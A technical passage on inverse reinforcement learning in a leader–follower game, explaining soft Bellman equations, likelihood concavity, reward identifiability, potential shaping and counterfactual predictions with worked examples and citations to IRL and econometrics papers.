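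The leader can compute the example's probabilities with three logarithms. In a larger problem, it has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for each candidate reward before it can evaluate the likelihood, because Q and V change with the reward. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes maximum likelihood as two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose the reward, and the inner one is to find the policy that a follower with that reward would use.

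The simplest way to solve the inner problem is to start with a guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly. According to Rawat and Rust, the computation required for each application, or sweep, is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ. Reducing it a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 but about 460 at γ = 0.99, so the most patient followers take the most computation to model. An alternative, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving a system of linear equations, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of states.

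The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the follower's situation. If there are six continuous quantities and the leader divides each into ten levels, there are a million states. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, when states are continuous, no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case.

The likelihood takes even more computation in a leader–follower game, because each leader policy gives the follower different rewards r^π and transition probabilities P^π, and so a different planning problem. If the record covers 50 policies and the search tries 200 candidate rewards, the leader has 10,000 planning problems to solve. The leader has good reason to vary its policy, as the gift example showed, but with a farsighted follower every extra policy makes the likelihood slower to compute. Much of the research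 on algorithms is about how to avoid solving all these problems in full.

### Errors in the transition probabilities become errors in the reward

The leader can estimate a myopic follower's reward without knowing the transition probabilities, but a farsighted follower's Q depends on them. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the standard likelihood-based and entropy-based methods need the true transition probabilities or a high-quality simulator.

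Suppose R always leads to y, but the leader believes that it leads to y 80% of the time and to x 20% of the time. The leader then calculates the expected value after R as 0.8 × 2.127 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 1.840, but the true value is 2.127. To explain why the follower goes left only 39.3% of the time, the leader has to estimate α as 0.71 instead of its true value, 1. The 0.29 error in α equals the 0.2 error in the probability times the 1.434 difference between V(y) and V(x).

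With a long horizon, the difference in value between two states can be much larger than any single reward. If two states differ in value by 50, an error of one percentage point in the probability of reaching one rather than the other shifts the estimated reward by 0.5. The leader may also have the least information where it needs it, because the follower's plan takes account of actions it rarely chooses and states it rarely visits.

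The record contains some evidence about transitions because it includes the state that followed each action. Rawat and Rust write the full likelihood as the product of the choice probabilities and the probabilities of the observed transitions, so the leader can estimate both from the same data. This works if the follower's beliefs about transitions are correct, an assumption that economists call rational expectations and that Rawat and Rust describe as strong.

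### The leader's plans for later matter now

A myopic follower considers only the leader's policy for the current step, while a farsighted follower also considers everything the leader has announced for later steps. The policy affects V through r^π and P^π at each future step. To evaluate the likelihood, the leader therefore needs a record of its whole announced policy, including what it said it would do in states the follower never reached.

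In the example, let q be the probability that R leads to y. Then Q(R) = 0.693 + 1.434q, so the leader can change the follower's first choice by changing q, without changing any reward. The strength of the follower's reaction depends on V(y) − V(x), which the leader never sees.

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader in this position, which sees only the follower's trajectories and tries to improve its own policy by gradient steps. In its formula, the effect of a small policy change on the follower's Q is a discounted sum over future states. Each term is the state's value V multiplied by the change in the log-probability of reaching it. For q, the sum reduces to V(y) − V(x) = 1.434.

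A leader that used the trivial reward log ν would find V(x) = V(y) = 0, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. It would compute a gradient of zero and conclude that the follower doesn't care where R leads. Kusaka and colleagues show that such errors are harmless when a single agent learns its own policy but bias the leader's gradient.

### Why the log-likelihood of one choice may not be concave

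With a farsighted follower, the log-likelihood may not be concave even if the reward is linear.

The log-probability of one choice is η(Q(s,b) − V(s)). Q is the immediate reward, which is linear in θ, plus a discounted average of later values of V. Both Q and V are convex in θ (they curve upwards), because the log-sum-exp of convex functions is convex. The −V term therefore curves the log-likelihood downwards, as the leader would like, but the Q term curves it upwards, and either effect can be larger. For a myopic follower, Q is linear, so the log-likelihood is concave.

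Suppose the leader knows that α = 1 and sees one follower go right at the start. As a function of c, the probability of this choice is

ν(R) = (1 + e^c) / (1 + e^c + 2e).

The likelihood equals 17.3% at c = −2, 26.9% at c = 0 and 60.7% at c = 2. Its logarithm is not concave in c, because concavity would require the value at c = 0 to be at least 32.4%, the geometric mean of the other two.

The curve bends upwards because the follower's sensitivity to c depends on c. If the rewarded action in y had a very low reward, the follower would seldom take it, so a slightly higher reward would hardly affect its decision to go right. At c = −10, the slope of the log-likelihood is about 0.00004. A gradient search starting there would barely move, even though the likelihood is much higher at larger values of c.

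### Why complete episodes behave better

Now suppose that the leader also sees the second choice, and that the follower took the paying action in y. The log-probability of the two choices together is

[V(y) − V(start)] + [c − V(y)] = c − V(start).

V(y) made the first term bend upwards, and the second choice cancels V(y). This leaves a linear function minus a convex function, which is concave. If the follower had taken the other action, the result would be −V(start), which is also concave.

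The same cancellation works in general. Add up γ^t(Q_t − V_t) over the steps t of a complete episode, where Q_t is the value of the chosen action and V_t the value of the state at that step. Each Q_t equals r_t + γE[V_{t+1}], where the expectation is over the possible next states. If the leader averages over all episodes that the true transition probabilities generate, E[V_{t+1}] has the same average as the value of the state that the follower actually reached. Every V after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average weighted log-likelihood is therefore

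η { E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] − E[V₀] }.

With a linear reward, the first part is linear in θ and V₀ is convex, so the expression is concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove the equivalence in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for finite-horizon problems, including those with infinitely many states and actions. The cancellation requires only that the transition probabilities be right, so it works even if the follower doesn't obey the quantal response model. If the leader has used several policies, it adds up one concave function for each, and the sum is also concave.

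The weights γ^t need some care. Gleave and Toyer include them so that the terms cancel exactly, and they note that when γ is below 1 the result is not a true probability. With γ = 0.9, the weighted version counts a follower's tenth choice only 39% as much as its first, although the tenth may be just as informative. But the leader does not need the weights to get concavity. Without them, the average log-likelihood of a complete episode is

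η { E[Σ_t r_t] − E[V₀] − (1 − γ) E[V₁ + V₂ + …] },

in which every V has a minus sign. The ordinary likelihood is therefore concave under the same conditions.

The slope of the weighted version is η times the difference between the observed and predicted feature totals, so the best estimate makes the two match. This extends the coffee shop rule, that predicted sales must equal actual sales, to totals over whole episodes. When γ = 1, the curvature is −η² times the covariance of F, summed over the steps that a follower with weights θ would take. The myopic formula has the same form, but with the covariance of φ.

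### Why an episode is not simply one big choice

The expression c − V(start) suggests a shortcut. When transitions are deterministic, an episode's probability is proportional to exp(η × total reward), as if the follower made one logit choice among complete paths. In the example, the two paths that go left each have a total reward of 1, and the other two have total rewards of 2 and 0. The probability of going left is therefore 2e/(2e + e² + 1) = 39.3%, which is correct.

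Gleave and Toyer warn that doing the same for random transitions, by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, makes the modelled follower too fond of risk. If R leads to x or y with equal chance, this shortcut predicts that the follower goes left 51% of the time, when the correct figure is 57%. It also implies that followers who go right end up in y 81% of the time, as though they could influence which state they reach. The soft Bellman equation avoids this by averaging over the next state before the follower compares its actions.

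### When concavity fails

The cancellation relied on an average over all possible episodes, but a real record contains only some of them. If an action can lead to several states, Q includes the value of each, but the record contains only the state that occurred.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step game in which this matters. At the start, one action leads to y for certain and the other leads to x or y with equal chance. Neither pays anything. In both x and y, one action pays an unknown amount and the other pays 0. The record consists of one episode, in which the follower takes the uncertain action, lands in y and takes the paying action there. With η = 1, three candidate rewards give these choices the following probabilities:

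| Unknown reward in x | Unknown reward in y | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 27% |
| −1 | 3 | 19% |
| −4 | 2 | 23% |

The middle candidate is exactly halfway between the other two and fits worse than both. No concave function can dip like this, so the leader loses the guarantee that there is only one peak. There may still be only one, since a path around the dip may exist.

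The difficulty comes from a leftover term. The follower's first choice depends on ½V(x) + ½V(y). If the follower then lands in y, its second choice subtracts V(y), which leaves ½(V(x) − V(y)). If it lands in x, the leftover has the opposite sign. These terms average out over many episodes, and Gleave and Toyer consider the cancellation a reasonable approximation for large records. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider it unclear whether a leader can always maximise the likelihood efficiently when transitions are random.

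They analyse a substitute that leaves out the leftover term and maximises the observed total reward minus the expected V₀. It is always concave for a linear reward, and it agrees with maximum likelihood when transitions are certain. But chance affects the estimate more. If followers who took the uncertain action landed in y unusually often, the observed feature totals would rise even though their choices were the same.

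Incomplete episodes cause a similar problem. If the record stops before the game does, the last Q contributes a γV term that no later choice cancels, as happened in the two-step example when the leader saw only the first choice. This matters less if the follower is as likely to be in any given state at the end of the record as at the start, because the uncancelled γV at the end is then outweighed, on average, by the −V at the start.

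If the leader has the wrong transition probabilities, the expected V inside Q differs systematically from the average V of the states the follower reaches, and collecting more episodes doesn't remove the difference. If the leader estimates the transition probabilities and the reward together, Q contains products of the two sets of unknowns, so concavity in θ alone doesn't guarantee that the joint problem is concave.

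Finally, the reward may not be linear in θ, for instance if the leader represents it with a neural network. The average log-likelihood is still concave in the reward, but not necessarily in the network's weights. The slope formula still holds if we replace φ with the slope of the reward. Gleave and Toyer say that the method loses its feature-matching justification in this case but still appears to work well in practice.

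### Maximum likelihood still works

Maximum likelihood remains a sound principle despite these difficulties. In any state, the average log-probability that a model gives to the follower's actual choices is highest when the model's choice probabilities are the true ones, whether those probabilities come from immediate rewards or from a long plan. A lack of concavity makes the maximum harder to find but doesn't change its location. Rawat and Rust add that Q and V vary smoothly with θ, so the usual large-sample theory applies, including the result that no other well-behaved estimator is more precise. That theory still requires the data to identify a single θ.

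An ordinary logit regression on immediate rewards fails when the follower plans ahead, so the leader has to work out how the action values depend on the reward. In the two-step example it can do this by hand, provided it knows that R, the second action in y and both actions in x have reward 0. The 88% share in y gives c = 2, so V(y) = 2.127, and V(x) = 0.693. The log-odds of the first choice are −0.434, so α = −0.434 − 0.693 + 2.127 = 1. With these values, the leader correctly predicts that 57% of followers will go left if R is changed to lead to x or y with equal probability.

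## Which rewards produce exactly the same behaviour?

In the two-step example, the leader could work out the reward for going left only because it already knew four of the other rewards. Without that knowledge, infinitely many rewards fit the follower's choices perfectly, and more data from the same policy doesn't narrow them down. There is exactly one such reward for every way of assigning values to the states.

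### One reward for every value function

Suppose the leader has kept to one policy π for so long that it knows the follower's choice probabilities ν(b|s) exactly. It also knows η, γ and the transition probabilities P^π. Now pick any function v that gives a number to each state. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, exactly one reward produces ν and also gives the follower the state value V = v:

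r(s,b) = (1/η) log ν(b|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s,b) v(s′).

(Here r(s,b) is the reward averaged over the leader's actions.)

Only rewards given by the formula above produce exactly the same behaviour. The choice rule requires Q(s,b) = v(s) + (1/η) log ν(b|s), and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives that formula.

We still have to check that this reward works. Putting Q into the second line of the soft Bellman equation gives

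(1/η) log Σ_b exp(η v(s)) ν(b|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v must be the follower's true state value and ν its policy. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness directly. If V were another solution, then in the state where V exceeds v by the most, the excess could be no larger than γ times itself, so it could not be positive. The same argument rules out a shortfall.

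Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so we observe only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free parameters, one for each state, which are the state values in the theorem. The same holds for a game with a last step once we fix the value at the end, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to infinitely many states and actions.

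### A second reward for the two-step example

The two-step example has three states and six rewards, so three parameters are free. Lowering both rewards in y by 1.434 and raising the reward of R from 0 to 1.434 gives a different reward function with the same behaviour. V(y) falls from 2.127 to 0.693, but Q(R) stays at 1.434 + 0.693 = 2.127. The gap between the two actions in y also stays at 2, so every choice probability is unchanged.

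The table compares this alternative with the true reward and with the trivial reward log ν, the member of the family with v = 0 in every state.

| | True reward | Alternative | log ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | −0.93 |
| R | 0 | 1.43 | −0.50 |
| Either action in x | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Better action in y | 2 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Other action in y | 0 | −1.43 | −2.13 |
| V(y) − V(x) | 1.43 | 0 | 0 |
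| Goes left when R leads to y | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Goes left when R leads to x or y with equal chance | 57.0% | 39.3% | 39.3% |

The three rewards differ in the last row. Under both false rewards, x and y are worth the same to the follower, so it wouldn't care where R leads.

This also explains why the myopic fit matched the old policy perfectly but failed under the new one. In both false rewards, the reward for L is 0.434 lower than for R, the same gap as in the myopic regression. A follower with the reward log ν gains nothing by planning, because every state has the same value, so it makes the same choices at any γ. The myopic fit therefore corresponds to a member of the family.

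The leader therefore can't tell from choices under one policy whether the follower plans ahead. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs.

### Potential shaping

When one member of the family is subtracted from another, log ν cancels, leaving the potential-shaping term γ E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(state), where Φ(s) is the amount by which the value of s differs between the two. In the alternative above, Φ is 1.434 in y and zero elsewhere, so the reward for the action that leads to y rises by 1.434 and the reward for each action in y falls by the same amount.

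The name goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities. The last row of the table is consistent with this result because their added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, whereas the alternative adds 1.434 for choosing R, wherever R leads. If the follower instead received 1.434 on arriving in y, it would receive it only half the time under the new policy. Q(R) would then be 0.717 + 0.693 = 1.410, and the prediction of 57.0% would be right. The two kinds of added reward were indistinguishable while R always led to y.

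The same point applies when the leader's action a decides where R leads. If we shape r(s,a,b) separately for each a, using the transition probabilities for that a, then averaging over any leader policy gives the right shaping term for that policy. The shaping therefore doesn't change the follower's behaviour under any leader policy. But a leader that has used only one policy doesn't know how the reward divides among its actions, as in the shop with 50:50 gifts.

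Magnac and Thesmar had already found the family in econometrics. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, they proved that two rewards which produce the same choices can differ only by a potential, and Cao and colleagues later gave the corresponding result for followers with an entropy bonus. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the econometric version in a form that makes the role of planning easy to see. Choose a reference action J. Let r_b be the list of rewards for action b in each state, and P_b the matrix of its transition probabilities. Then

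r_b = (I − γP_b)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ r_J + a term the leader can calculate from ν.

Once we fix the rewards of action J in every state, the equation determines all the other rewards. If γ = 0, the matrices disappear and the equation gives only the difference r_b − r_J. The leader can then set r_J to zero and still predict a myopic follower correctly. With a farsighted follower, the matrices mix the rewards of different states and change with the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that, for this reason, the common convention of setting one action's payoff to zero is not harmless in dynamic models.

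### Which ambiguities matter?

Potential shaping is one of several changes to the reward that can leave the follower's behaviour unchanged. Whether such a change matters depends on what the leader wants to know.

| Change to the reward | Behaviour under the same policy | Behaviour under a new policy | Follower's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant added everywhere | No effect | No effect | Changes the level but not gains and losses |
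| A separate constant for each state | No effect if myopic, usually an effect if farsighted | No effect if myopic, usually an effect if farsighted | Matters if the policy changes which states occur |
| Potential shaping | No effect | Matters if transition probabilities change | Changes the level, and often gains and losses too |
| Rewards multiplied by k, η divided by k | No effect | Matters only if the policy adds known amounts | Changes the size of gains and losses but not their sign |

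Adding a constant c to the follower's reward at every step doesn't change its behaviour, because this raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and the follower's choices depend only on differences in value. The behaviour can change if the follower is able to leave the game. For example, if a buyer can close its account for a known payoff of zero, an extra $3 of pleasure a week makes it less likely to close the account, and the leader can detect this.

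The leader can make the rewards in each state average zero without changing how a myopic follower behaves, but in general it can't do this for a farsighted one. In the two-step example, the resulting rewards are −0.217 and 0.217 at the start, 0 and 0 in x, and 1 and −1 in y. If the leader uses these rewards for a follower that plans ahead, it predicts that 30% will go left even under the old policy. The true figure is 39%, so the data rule out these rewards for a farsighted follower.

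Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the state doesn't change a farsighted follower's behaviour if its actions don't affect which state comes next. Suppose the coffee shop hands out coupons at random. The buyer might enjoy having a coupon regardless of which coffee it buys, but its purchases would never show this. If the shop then starts giving coupons only with large bags, that enjoyment becomes a reason to buy a large bag.

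Potential shaping affects welfare even more directly than behaviour. The theorem lets V be any function, so the follower's choices alone put no limit on how well off it is. They may not even reveal whether a new policy helps or harms the follower. For example, when R changes to lead to x or y with equal chance, the follower's value at the start falls by 0.37 under the true reward but does not fall under the alternative.

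The scale of the reward matters once the policy involves known prices. From one price list, the shop can't tell a buyer with η = 1 and values of $10 and $6 from one with η = 2 and values of $9 and $5.50, because the second buyer's net values are half as large but the buyer is twice as sensitive to them. If the price of the large bag rises to $9, the first buyer takes it 42% of the time and the second takes it 21% of the time. The leader therefore needs to know η or estimate it along with the reward.

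### Predictions that every reward in the set shares

The leader doesn't need the true reward to answer a question if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. Economists call a prediction about a changed environment a counterfactual, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the conditions under which the data determine it.

Rewards that produce the same behaviour still do so when the leader adds the same known amounts to each. If the leader pays the follower an extra 0.5 for going left, all three rewards in the table above predict that 52% of followers will go left, because shaping and the bonus are additive. The same holds for a known price change when η is known. The rewards also still agree when the leader removes an action, provided the remaining transitions stay the same. If the leader takes away the better action in y, all three rewards predict that 84% of followers will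 go left.

Percentage changes are less reliable, because a percentage of an unknown amount is itself unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use Rust's bus engines as an example. Rust predicted how engine replacements would respond to a higher replacement cost, assuming that it did not depend on the bus's mileage. Without such an assumption, the data determine the effect of a fixed dollar increase but not that of a 10% increase.

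When transition probabilities change, different rewards in the set generally predict different behaviour, as in the two-step example. Rawat and Rust make the same point about shaped rewards. This is a problem for a leader, since a new policy is often meant to change what follows from the follower's actions. Knowing the form of the reward can help. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions of this type are determined once we accept the studies' assumptions about functional form, though the predictions are then only as reliable as those assumptions.

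Kalouptsidi and colleagues also used data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops, to test how much this matters. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. They estimated these costs from land resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model gave the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

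The follower's welfare is even harder to determine than its behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the data can determine welfare only if they determine behaviour, and that determining behaviour is not enough. In the two-step example, if the leader doubled every reward, 21% of followers would go left under every member of the set. But the follower would gain 1.63 from the doubling under the true reward and lose 1.00 under log ν, where every reward is negative. The follower's choices don't determine where zero lies, so the leader can't tell whether the doubling helps or harms the follower.

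### Ranges instead of single answers

When rewards in the set give different answers, the leader can report the range of those answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. The analyst imposes only assumptions that seem safe, for example that costs are positive or that profits rise with demand. A computer then searches all the rewards that satisfy these assumptions and fit the data, and finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest. Under mild conditions every value in between is also possible, so the two endpoints describe the whole range. The paper also provides confidence sets that allow for sampling error.

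In the two-step example, suppose the leader knows that L has reward 1, both actions in x have reward 0, and R has a reward between −0.5 and 0.5. The follower's first choice requires V(y) − V(x) = 1.434 − r(R), which lies between 0.934 and 1.934. If R starts to lead to x or y with equal chance, the share going left must rise from 39% to between 51% and 63%, and the follower's value at the start must fall by between 0.26 and 0.47. The leader can therefore tell that the change will send more followers left and make them worse off, even though it still doesn't know the reward.

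Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the method to a study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. Of the three types of subsidy in that study, those tied to export revenue gave the highest net return, and those for the cost of starting to export (entry subsidies) gave the lowest. Das, Roberts and Tybout had set several unknown payoffs to zero, including the scrap value, which is what a firm recovers when it stops exporting. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions only if scrap values are the same in every state. If they can vary, entry subsidies might give the highest net return.

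An analyst who has to fix some parameters can also choose which ones to fix based on the prediction they want to make. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) studies which parameters to fix so that a given prediction is least sensitive to small errors in their values.

Sometimes the leader needs a single answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit, is smallest. With a range of 51% to 63%, the leader should predict 57%, which can be wrong by at most 6 percentage points. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. They criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward that fits and acting as if it were true, because it gives no idea of how large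 the loss might be.

The approach resembles the pessimistic leader of Chen and colleagues, but unlike their confidence set, its set of candidate rewards doesn't shrink as data accumulate. It can also be too cautious, because it gives full weight to rewards that the leader may find far-fetched. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they assume no probabilities over the candidates. So far their algorithm, Rob-ReL, can only estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they have tested it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.

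The measure shows how little the leader can learn from one policy. If the leader in the two-step example knows nothing about the reward of R, the share going left under the new policy could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The safest prediction is 50%, which has a worst-case error of 50 percentage points. No number of extra episodes under the old policy would reduce that error.

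## What extra data or assumptions pin the reward down?

A leader that has used only one policy can't separate the follower's reward for an action from the value of the state that action leads to. It can separate them by changing its policy so that the action leads somewhere else, then watching how the follower responds. If it can't change its policy, it has to assume something about the reward, and some common assumptions are stronger than they look.

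### Changing where an action leads

In the two-step example, let q again be the probability that R leads to y. Write d for the reward of L minus the reward of R, and D for V(y) − V(x). The log-odds of going left are then

d − qD.

With q = 1 the log-odds are −0.434, and with q = 1/2 they are 0.283. This gives two equations:

d − D = −0.434

d − D/2 = 0.283

Subtracting the first from the second gives D/2 = 0.717, so D = 1.434 and d = 1. These are the true values, and the leader found them without knowing any of the rewards beforehand. It can also predict the follower's first choice for every other q.

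The leader still can't determine two amounts, one added equally to the rewards of both actions at the start and one added equally to the rewards of all four actions in x and y. Neither affects any choice, because every episode has exactly one choice at the start and one in x or y.

The size of the change in policy matters a great deal for accuracy. Suppose the leader records 1,000 episodes with q = 1 and another 1,000 with a second value of q:

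| Second value of q | Log-odds of going left | Standard error of d | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With a second value of 0.9, the leader divides a small difference in log-odds by 0.1, which multiplies the sampling error by ten. The leader would need about 36 times as many episodes to estimate d as accurately as with 0.5. The most informative choice in the table is q = 0, where both actions lead to x and the log-odds equal d.

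A small change also magnifies mistakes about the transition probabilities. If the leader believes that the second q is 0.9 when the true value is 0.95, it will estimate D as 0.72 and d as 0.28, no matter how many episodes it records.

### The general result

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough. Suppose the leader sees two followers with the same reward, or one follower at two different times, and the discount factors or the transition probabilities differ. The formula from the previous section gives the reward in terms of each follower's choices and state values. Both versions must give the same reward, so for every state and action

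(1/η) log ν₁(b|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,b) v₁(s′) = (1/η) log ν₂(b|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,b) v₂(s′).

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown state values. Whether they have a single solution depends on a condition that Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing". Take any two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, for which

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,b) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,b) w₂(s′)

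in every state and for every action. The two environments are value-distinguishing if this can happen only when at least one of the functions is constant. Each side of the equation is a potential-shaping term for one of the environments. The condition therefore requires that only a constant can be added to the reward without changing behaviour in one environment or the other.

If the condition holds, at most one reward fits both followers, up to a constant. If none fits, the leader learns that something in its model is wrong. Perhaps the two followers have different rewards.

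Observing followers with two different discount factors can help identify the reward in the same way as observing a follower under two policies. In the two-step example, the log-odds of going left for a general discount factor are d − γqD, so halving γ has the same effect as halving q. A follower with γ = 0.5 would go left 57% of the time under the original policy, and a myopic follower (γ = 0) would have log-odds of exactly d. To use this, the leader has to know each follower's discount factor, which is often difficult to determine.

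Cao and colleagues illustrate the result with a random problem with ten states and five actions. Starting from six random points, they first fitted a reward to the exact choice probabilities of a follower with γ = 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the choices almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the choices of a follower with γ = 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error. They used exact probabilities, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity disappears but not how many observations a leader would need.

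### A test the leader can run in advance

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action b, place two n × n matrices side by side,

[ I − γ₁P₁,b   I − γ₂P₂,b ],

where I is the identity matrix and P₁,b and P₂,b hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Then stack these blocks for all the actions. The leader can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are independent. The missing one corresponds to the constant. With three followers, the analogous matrix needs rank 3n − 1.

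This matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a leader that knows them can check, before announcing a second policy, whether it would reveal the reward. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the follower's moves went astray (a noise level of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other).

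If the leader has to estimate the transition probabilities, small random errors can raise the rank of the matrix, so it can pass the test when the true matrix would fail. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test, which requires the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to be greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. This singular value measures how close the matrix is to losing another unit of rank. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Even a matrix that passes can have a singular value small enough to magnify errors in the choice probabilities, as happened with q = 0.9.

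For two followers that differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. It fails if some non-constant function of the state has an expected value at the next step that never depends on the follower's action. This happens, for example, when the state includes the weather, which the follower cannot affect.

### When no number of environments is enough

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the follower's actions and of the rest of the state, no number of followers or environments can identify the reward. The weather is one such part, so a coffee buyer's purchases can't show whether the buyer is happier in sunny weeks, just as they couldn't show whether the buyer enjoys coupons handed out at random.

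The leader may still be able to predict the follower's behaviour in a third environment after seeing followers in two others. Every reward that fits the first two environments will predict behaviour in the third correctly if and only if seeing a follower there would add no information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition, which the leader can check without data from the third environment.

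Rolland and colleagues test this in a grid where a wind blows the follower one cell in a random direction at each step. Four followers, each facing a different distribution of winds, weren't enough to determine the reward, and adding more wouldn't have helped. But the reward fitted to these four still gave the right behaviour under a new distribution of winds. They conjecture that the number of followers needed for this depends on how many directions the wind can take.

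A model in which a company chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random gave a similar result. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward was ambiguous. The condition for prediction still held for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6.

### When the follower cares about the leader's action itself

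These results assume that the reward r(s,b) is the same in every environment, but a new leader policy can change the averaged reward r^π. If the change is a known price, the leader can subtract it. If the follower cares about the leader's action in some unknown way, part of the reward stays hidden under every policy.

In the two-step example, the leader's action decides whether R leads to x or y. Suppose the follower gets an extra reward of 1.434 for being sent to y, but the reward for each action in y is 1.434 lower. Then Q(R) is 1.434q + 0.693 for every q, the same as under the true reward. The leader therefore can't tell whether the follower values being sent to y or the actions available there.

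This ambiguity doesn't affect the leader's choice of policy, because the follower would respond the same way under either reward to anything the leader could announce. It would matter if the follower gained a new way of reaching y, for example if L started to lead there.

### Assuming the same reward at every step

A leader that can't vary its policy may be able to learn more about the reward from the follower's choices near the end of the game. At the last step the follower has no future steps to plan for, and at the step before it has one, so its choices at different steps resemble those of followers with different degrees of patience. If the reward is the same at every step, any change in behaviour must come from planning.

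The farsighted coffee buyer gets a $1 coupon with every large bag. For a buyer without a coupon, the log-odds of choosing a large bag over nothing are 2 in the final week and 2.85 the week before. The leader attributes the extra 0.85 to the value of having a coupon next week and divides it by γ = 0.9, which gives a difference of 0.94 between the values of the states with and without a coupon. The buyer's final-week choices with and without a coupon account for all of this difference, so the leader can conclude that the buyer gets no pleasure from simply having a coupon.

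Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), for problems with deterministic transitions and no reward at the end. Cao and colleagues extend it to random transitions and any known final reward. They require that the follower can reach every state after the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions lead it to spend its time in sufficiently different states. With random transitions, the second condition holds if the game is long enough and each state has as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states.

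The first condition fails if the follower alternates between two groups of states, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other leaves every choice unchanged. Assuming the same reward at every step doesn't help in the two-step example either, because the follower never visits the same state at two different steps.

The assumption is false if tastes change over time. A myopic buyer who valued large bags $0.85 more in the first week, perhaps because guests were coming, would make the same choices as the farsighted buyer. Chen and colleagues let the reward differ from step to step, so their leader can't use this method. The method also requires the follower to know when the game will end, and the leader needs many complete episodes to estimate a separate set of choice probabilities for each step.

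### Assuming that only the state matters

Another common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. This suits a driver who cares only about reaching the destination. Any preference between actions must then come from where they lead:

log(ν(b|s)/ν(b′|s)) = ηγ Σ_s′ (P(s′|s,b) − P(s′|s,b′)) v(s′).

The leader solves these equations for v and then calculates the reward. One policy is enough if, for every non-constant function of the state, the function's expected value at the next step depends on the action in at least one state. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition applies to two followers with different discount factors.

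When transitions are deterministic, Cao and colleagues express the condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the follower can move to either one from some third state. The leader can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Fu, Luo and Levine gave a similar result in 2018, but Cao and colleagues found its conditions on the available actions unclear and, on some readings, insufficient.

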